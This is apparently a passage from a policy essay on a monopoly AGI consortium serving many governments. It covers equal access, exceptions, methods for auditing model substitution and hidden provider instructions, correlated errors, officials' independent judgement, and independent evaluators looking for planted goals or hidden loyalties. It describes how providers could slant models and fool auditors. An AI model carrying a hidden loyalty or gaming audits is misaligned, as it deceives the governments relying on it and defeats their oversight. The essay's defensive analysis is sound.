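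Equal access also gives governments a shared interest in finding the model's faults, because they all use the same one. Suppose 150 governments search independently for a slant in the model, and each has a 1% chance per year of finding it. The chance that at least one finds it in a given year is then about 78%, and the discovery would help them all. If each government had its own version, a fault in one would be only weak evidence about the others. The 78% figure is optimistic, since governments might leave the search to each other or rely on the developer's own tools.

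### Exceptions and who grants them

A safety limit that applies to every customer is consistent with access neutrality. For example, if the system refuses to help any government design a pathogen, it favours none of them. The difficult cases are limits that apply only to some customers.

Under the draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI, non-members in good standing may buy access to models that the project has, in Forethought's words, "chosen to make open-access". This is a weaker position than outsiders had under the original Intelsat treaty, when they paid the same rates as members for the same type of service. The two serious arguments for the change are that access is a reward for obeying the ban on frontier training and that some capabilities are too dangerous to sell widely.

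The first argument justifies cutting off a state that breaks the ban better than it justifies a lower tier for states that respect it. A non-member that respects the ban has already done what the consortium wanted. Giving it a weaker adviser might still encourage it to join and share the costs, but that reason is commercial and has little to do with safety.

The danger argument supports limits on particular capabilities. A consortium could withhold tools for breaking into computers from outsiders and still give them its best forecasts and budget analysis. The line would be hard to draw. An AI system that can find the weak points in a power grid for the engineers who maintain it can also find them for an attacker, and good analysis of an opponent's position is a strategic asset. The US also cited security when it cut foreign users off from two Anthropic models in 2026, so a broad security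 exception could make the rule ineffective. Both older systems had security exceptions. The Intelsat treaty did not apply to separate satellites used solely for national security, and the US alone decided when to deny GPS to a region.

The rule's effect therefore depends largely on who grants the exceptions. Under the draft, members vote on whether a non-member is in good standing, although they compete with non-members in trade and diplomacy. The list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model but does not mention which models outsiders may use. If members treated the choice of models as an ordinary decision, the US could make it alone.

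The original Intelsat had stronger safeguards on expulsion. Its assembly could expel a member only after considering the member's case and finding that the member had broken an obligation, and unresolved legal disputes between the organisation and its members went to arbitration. The AGI draft has no arbitration clause. An exception would be easier to defend if the treaty named the restricted capabilities in advance, made each restriction expire unless renewed, and let a person or body with no stake in the result hear appeals.

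### How a customer could check

Equal prices are easy to check if the developer publishes them, and equal waiting times are fairly easy to check if governments share their records. Checking that two customers are using the same model is much harder.

A shared model name is weak evidence that two users have the same system. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out that the system behind a name can vary by user, region or type of account. The weights may be the same while the standing instructions, filters or search tools differ, and providers often change these parts without changing the name. In April 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o unusually eager to please, then reversed the change within four days, and the name stayed the same throughout. OpenAI also attaches a code to its answers that is meant to identify the configuration that produced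 them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes over two months and found that none of the six model names they tested led reliably to a single configuration.

Customers can instead compare the answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a method in which an auditor sends the same prompts to two services many times. She measures whether answers from different services differ more than answers from the same service do, and how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a finding that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models produced text that did not match the output of the weights Meta had published. This shows that customers do not always get the model they were promised, probably because compressed models cost less to run.

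*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for detecting a provider that swaps in another model for only some requests. The test measures how surprising each answer would be if the promised model had written it, corrects for settings that affect all the answers, and counts the answers that still look out of place. With 200 requests, it usually caught a provider that substituted a different model for 10% of requests. In half of the 16 combinations of models and settings, it did so at least 99% of the time. It wrongly flagged honest providers in at most 6.9% of audits.

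The exception was the previous version of the same model, running on the developer's own platform with ordinary settings. When this was the substitute, the test never caught a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. A developer could therefore disadvantage some governments by sending some of their questions to the previous version. The auditor also needs the weights of the promised model, which a monopoly developer would be unlikely to hand over.

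A provider could break the equal-access rule without changing the model, by adding a hidden instruction to favour members in trade disputes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentProv* that a provider's added instructions can alter a model's text so much that tests wrongly indicate the model has been swapped. Their own test, based on which software tools the model chooses to use, caught every substitution among 630 pairs of models, with false alarms in 7% of cases where the provider had added instructions. This is an improvement for a customer who only wants to know which model is running. A government would also want to know about the added instructions, which a test that ignores their effects would miss.

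Two governments could check for unequal treatment by submitting each other's questions from their own accounts and comparing the answers. If Ghana's question about cocoa tariffs got a better answer from Belgium's account than from Ghana's, they would have grounds for a complaint. But they would have to trust each other with the questions, and the system might infer from the subject that the question was Ghana's. Rare discrimination would also be easy to miss. If the developer treated Ghana worse on one question in a thousand, a random sample of 200 questions would include such a case only 18% of the time. Ghana would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of including one.

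*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns that passing an equality test does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the samples it used. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider that learns which questions auditors ask and adjusts a changed system so that it still gives the original answers to them. Auditors might not detect the change even if they could ask unlimited questions.

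One proposed technical remedy is attestation. Hardware in the data centre would produce a signed fingerprint of the system that answered a request, and two governments could compare fingerprints without seeing the model's weights. The fingerprint would have to cover the instructions, filters and routing as well as the model, and governments would need good reason to trust the hardware. Matching fingerprints would show only that both governments had used the same system. They would still match if that system had a hidden tendency to treat one country, such as Ghana, differently.

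Comparing answers cannot show whether anyone has read the questions. To enforce the rule on queries, governments would need inspectors inside the data centres, or encryption that kept the developer from reading what its system was processing.

### Who could punish a monopolist

Even if Ghana proved its case, its strongest threat under rules like the American ones would be to leave. Vought's memo lets an agency end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, and the GSA clause lets the government suspend a model at any time. Neither threat would worry a monopoly developer much, because the government would lose its best source of advice and the developer would lose only one of perhaps 150 customers.

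A telephone customer can turn to a regulator with authority over the company, but a consortium would have no regulator above it unless its treaty created one. Its members would have to punish an organisation they owned, and any fine would reduce their own profits. The AGI draft also classes enforcement of the project's agreements as a major decision, so the US could block enforcement.

Arbitration would help if every customer with a right to equal access could use it. The original Intelsat treaty opened it to members and, with their consent, to former members. A customer from a country that had never joined had a right to equal rates but not to arbitration. National courts might not have helped such a customer either, because the treaty gave Intelsat's staff immunity from legal process for their official acts.

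States have more power over a provider if they keep control of something it needs. When they privatised Intelsat, they kept a small intergovernmental organisation, ITSO, to supervise the company's duty to provide non-discriminatory access. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) explains that the treaty now protects the states' interest in certain radio frequencies if the company uses them in ways the treaty does not allow.

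The founders of an AGI consortium would have a comparable power through their shares of the encrypted weights. Four of the nine founders could refuse to unlock a new model until the project treated Ghana fairly, but that would keep the model from every customer, including Ghana.

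## Second advisers, own expertise and other safeguards

Ghana would depend less on the founders' goodwill if it could compare the project's advice with another adviser's. Under a monopoly, that adviser would have to be either a weaker system or a second system from the same developer, and neither is as useful as a true rival.

### When a second biased adviser helps

Vijay Krishna and John Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, extended the cheap-talk model to a decision-maker who consults two experts. Both experts know the right answer but are biased, and the second hears what the first has said. Consulting both always helps if their biases are opposed, but if they are biased in the same direction, the decision-maker gains nothing by adding the more biased expert to the less biased one.

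Suppose the non-member state deciding how far to open its economy has two advisers, and its government knows that one wants a number 0.1 above the right answer and the other wants a number 0.1 below it. The government follows the first adviser unless the second names a number at least 0.2 below the first's, in which case it follows the second.

Suppose the right answer is 0.5 and the second adviser wants 0.4. If the first adviser says 0.5, the second would have to say 0.3 or less to change anything. Since 0.3 is no closer to 0.4 than 0.5 is, the second adviser has no reason to object. If the first adviser exaggerates and says 0.6, the second can say 0.4 and get exactly what it wants. The first adviser therefore does best by telling the truth.

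The rule fails when the answer is below 0.2, because the second adviser has no number low enough to name. The government then learns only that the answer is below 0.2. Even so, its average loss falls from 0.031 with one adviser to about 0.0007 with two. Krishna and Morgan prove that a single round of advice cannot reveal everything, but a longer debate in which the first adviser can reply might.

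Two advisers that both want a higher number do not correct each other in this way, because the second has no reason to expose a small exaggeration by the first. The government could instead question them separately and act on the lower answer, so that neither could raise the number by exaggerating alone. But if the advisers are two copies of one model, they will both exaggerate, so even the lower answer will be too high.

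### Copies share their mistakes

Copies also share honest mistakes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) repeatedly asked 15 small models 529 estimation questions. Averaging thirty answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced it by 74 to 79%. By the study's measure, thirty copies were worth about 1.1 independent advisers. When copies debated, their answers moved much closer together, but the error they shared did not change. A minister who saw two copies reach agreement this way would therefore learn very little about whether their advice was right.

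Models from different companies are less alike, but often not by much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from earlier research on other questions, and the models Spiro tested are old. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

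*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Both findings make a second opinion from a monopoly developer less useful to a government. Using a different developer does not guarantee independent errors either. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), switching to a checker from another model family did not reduce the number of errors it shared with the original judge. A second model seemed to help most when its errors differed from the first model's, though the study compared only a few combinations.

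A consortium could still train two advisers from one base model, using specifications written by members with opposing interests. This would give a government something like Krishna and Morgan's opposed experts on trade or taxation, and would probably cost far less than a second frontier model. Comparing the two advisers' answers would not reveal mistakes both had inherited from the base model. The same staff would train both, and could tilt them the same way on subjects the members had not thought to dispute.

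### Smaller and older systems

Forethought's draft treaty would leave room for smaller rivals, because its permission rule covers only training runs above 10^27 floating-point operations. Epoch AI estimates that two open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download), Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, took 5.8 × 10^24 and 4.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a hundredth of that threshold. A state could train an adviser of that size without permission. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). But the project could change the threshold as training became more efficient, so it would partly control how good its rivals could become.

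Today's open-weight models are close to the frontier. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated that on 3 December the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag varies by subject, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer one for cybersecurity. All these figures compare open models with public ones, but the leading developers may have better unreleased models.

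The gap would probably grow under a monopoly, because the project would pay for much larger training runs while everyone else stayed below the threshold. By 2029, a government that relied on a model from 2026 would be getting its advice from a model that was three years old.

An old model would still have advantages if a government kept the weights on its own machines, because nobody could withdraw the model and the developer could not add a new slant to it. The ministry could put the same pension question to the old and new systems each year and, if the new one left out an option that the old one included, ask why. The difference might only mean that the new system was better, so somebody at the ministry would need to know enough about pensions to tell.

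### Forecasting before looking

Officials can protect their judgement by writing it down before they see the AI's. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this on 240 trainee teachers, who chose a plan for each classroom scenario and a reason for it. When the AI's advice was misleading, those who had judged first had 1.9 times the odds of getting both right, which would raise a 40% success rate to about 56%. They were also less likely to copy the bad advice completely. When the advice was good, they did slightly worse. That difference could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real loss.

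Governments often use the opposite order, showing officials an AI's assessment before they make their own. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, a Catalan system that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials see its rating, then confirm or change it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, though only 18% of the prisoners it rates high-risk reoffend. The low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that officials defer to the system, but because they see its rating first, nobody can find out what they would have thought without it. In two experiments modelled on RisCanvi, people judged criminal cases less accurately when they saw an AI's wrong assessment before giving their own.

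The order is not enough if officials have no time to think. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found that time pressure made people stay closer to the AI's suggestion, while those with more professional experience relied on it less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. A ministry should therefore make disagreeing with the system no more work than agreeing, for instance by asking for the same short explanation either way.

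Ministries should also score their staff's forecasts and the AI's on the same questions, and occasionally do some work without the system. A finance ministry might prepare one quarterly forecast a year by hand. The exercise would show how long the ministry would need to recover from a loss of access, and new staff would learn a method that older staff still remember. It would fail if officials treated it as a formality and copied last quarter's AI forecast.

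These safeguards cost money. As a rough example, suppose a ministry takes AI advice on 200 decisions a year, and each mistake costs €10 million. A unit of 50 people, which costs €6 million a year, makes its own forecasts first. When its answer is very different from the AI's, it orders a review for €100,000. This raises the share of bad advice that the ministry catches from 40% to 56%, as in the illustration from Yan's study, but the unit also sends 10% of the good advice to review.

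| € million | Good year (2% of advice is bad) | Bad year (20% is bad) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra mistakes avoided | +6.4 | +64.0 |
| Reviews of good advice | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| Staff | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| Net result if every review clears good advice | −1.6 | +56.4 |
| Net result if one review in ten rejects good advice | −21.2 | +40.4 |

If the reviewers never reject good advice, the unit pays for itself as long as at least about one year in 37 is bad. If they reject one good recommendation in ten, at least about one year in three has to be bad. Salaries therefore matter less than how often the reviewers reject good advice. A ministry with mediocre reviewers might do better to review only its largest decisions, plus a few others chosen at random so that the developer could not predict which ones it would check.

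A government's own expertise protects against more routes to control than any other safeguard. Expert staff can notice slanted advice, add an option the AI left out, and keep working if the developer cuts off access. They cannot find out what the other side in a negotiation has told an adviser that both sides use, and a poor state may be unable to afford them. Several small states could share a unit of experts if their interests were similar enough.

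### An evaluator with no power to give orders

A government with a few good economists would still need somebody to examine a model's weights and training data, because audits that can only question the model may miss a planted goal. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes that Congress give this work to the Government Accountability Office, which already answers to Congress, or to a new body similarly independent of the president. The evaluator would have a legal right to test the models that government offices use and would publish its results where possible. The foundation wants independent researchers and non-profit groups to start testing commercial models now, so that shutting them out later would be more noticeable.

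An international equivalent would have to be independent of the consortium's voting majority. For example, every country that uses the system, whether or not it is a member, could have one vote in electing the body's board. A fixed share of the project's revenue could fund the body, so that members could not cut its budget after a critical report.

The foundation warns that evaluation is "dual-use", because the access that lets a government check a model for hidden loyalties can also let it influence the model's behaviour. This risk is most serious when the evaluator is part of the executive, which developers already have reason to please. An evaluator that could read everything but could not approve, buy or change anything would have much less influence. It would still have some, because developers would train their models to pass its tests, and whoever wrote a test for "balanced" advice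 on trade would help decide what counted as balanced. Two evaluators with different appointing bodies would make that influence harder to abuse, though each would also be another place from which someone could steal the weights.

The foundation suggests that developers might welcome testing, since they could tell an official who wanted a hidden loyalty in a model that an evaluator would detect it. Today's methods are not reliable enough to ensure that, but a fair chance of discovery might still deter an official.

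### Votes, weights and kill switches

Votes work best against a visible slant, so every change to the model specification could take effect after a delay of, say, three months, with the old and new versions both available in the meantime. Governments could run their old files through both and compare the answers. The project would have to run two systems during the delay, and the comparison would miss any slant present in both.

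The founders' shares of the encrypted weights guard against a member seizing the system, but would do little about slanted advice or a cut-off. The kill switches could make a cut-off more likely. If each of the nine leaders could shut the system down alone and had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, customers would have a nearly 9% chance of losing their adviser that year. Requiring two or three leaders to act together would make the service more reliable, but would slow the shutdown of a system that had become dangerous.

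### What to write down

Many government guidelines rely on a "human in the loop". AlgorithmWatch objects that an official can meet this requirement by skimming an answer and approving it, without overseeing anything. Britain's guidance, for example, tells officials to review AI output but assumes they can tell what the AI contributed. AlgorithmWatch also asks what a record should contain, and whether anybody will use it or only store it.

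A useful record for a pension reform would include the official's own first view, the prompt, every option the system offered, any options people added or removed, and the reason for the final choice. An auditor could later give another model the same prompt and see what had been missing. Records from several departments would also show when five papers that seemed to agree all came from one answer from the system, which, as AlgorithmWatch points out, no single reviewer could see.

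Records help mainly against agenda-setting and careless approval, and only after the event. Keeping them also takes time, and a complete set of a government's prompts would be valuable to spies, so the government should not store them on the developer's machines. If keeping records is too tedious, officials may turn to private accounts. They may also ask the system to write their reasons for them, which will make the record worthless, however long and clear it is. An auditor could guard against this by choosing a few files each year and asking the officials to explain them in person, without the system.

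### If safety requires a monopoly

Most of these safeguards would work better if governments had several independent frontier systems, but the monopoly might have been created to prevent that. Forethought argues that a single project could slow down, ban particularly harmful uses and protect its weights more easily. A second frontier developer would bring back some of the pressure to race, even if it sold only policy advice. A system good enough to find the first system's mistakes about monetary policy might also be good at AI research, the ability that the draft treaty is most intended to control.

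This is a strong objection to having many frontier developers. It is a weak objection to forecasting units, records or old models, because none of these creates a new frontier system. It partly applies to outside evaluators, who need access to the weights, but they could work inside the project's own data centres, where two differently trained advisers could also run.

A separately trained adviser above the threshold is the hard case. The draft treaty would allow one to be approved only if it could not automate AI research. That is roughly the right test, but the project would be applying it to its own competitor. It could refuse a rival because it feared the comparison, and give safety as the reason. A safety body with no stake in the project's revenue or its advice could apply the test instead.
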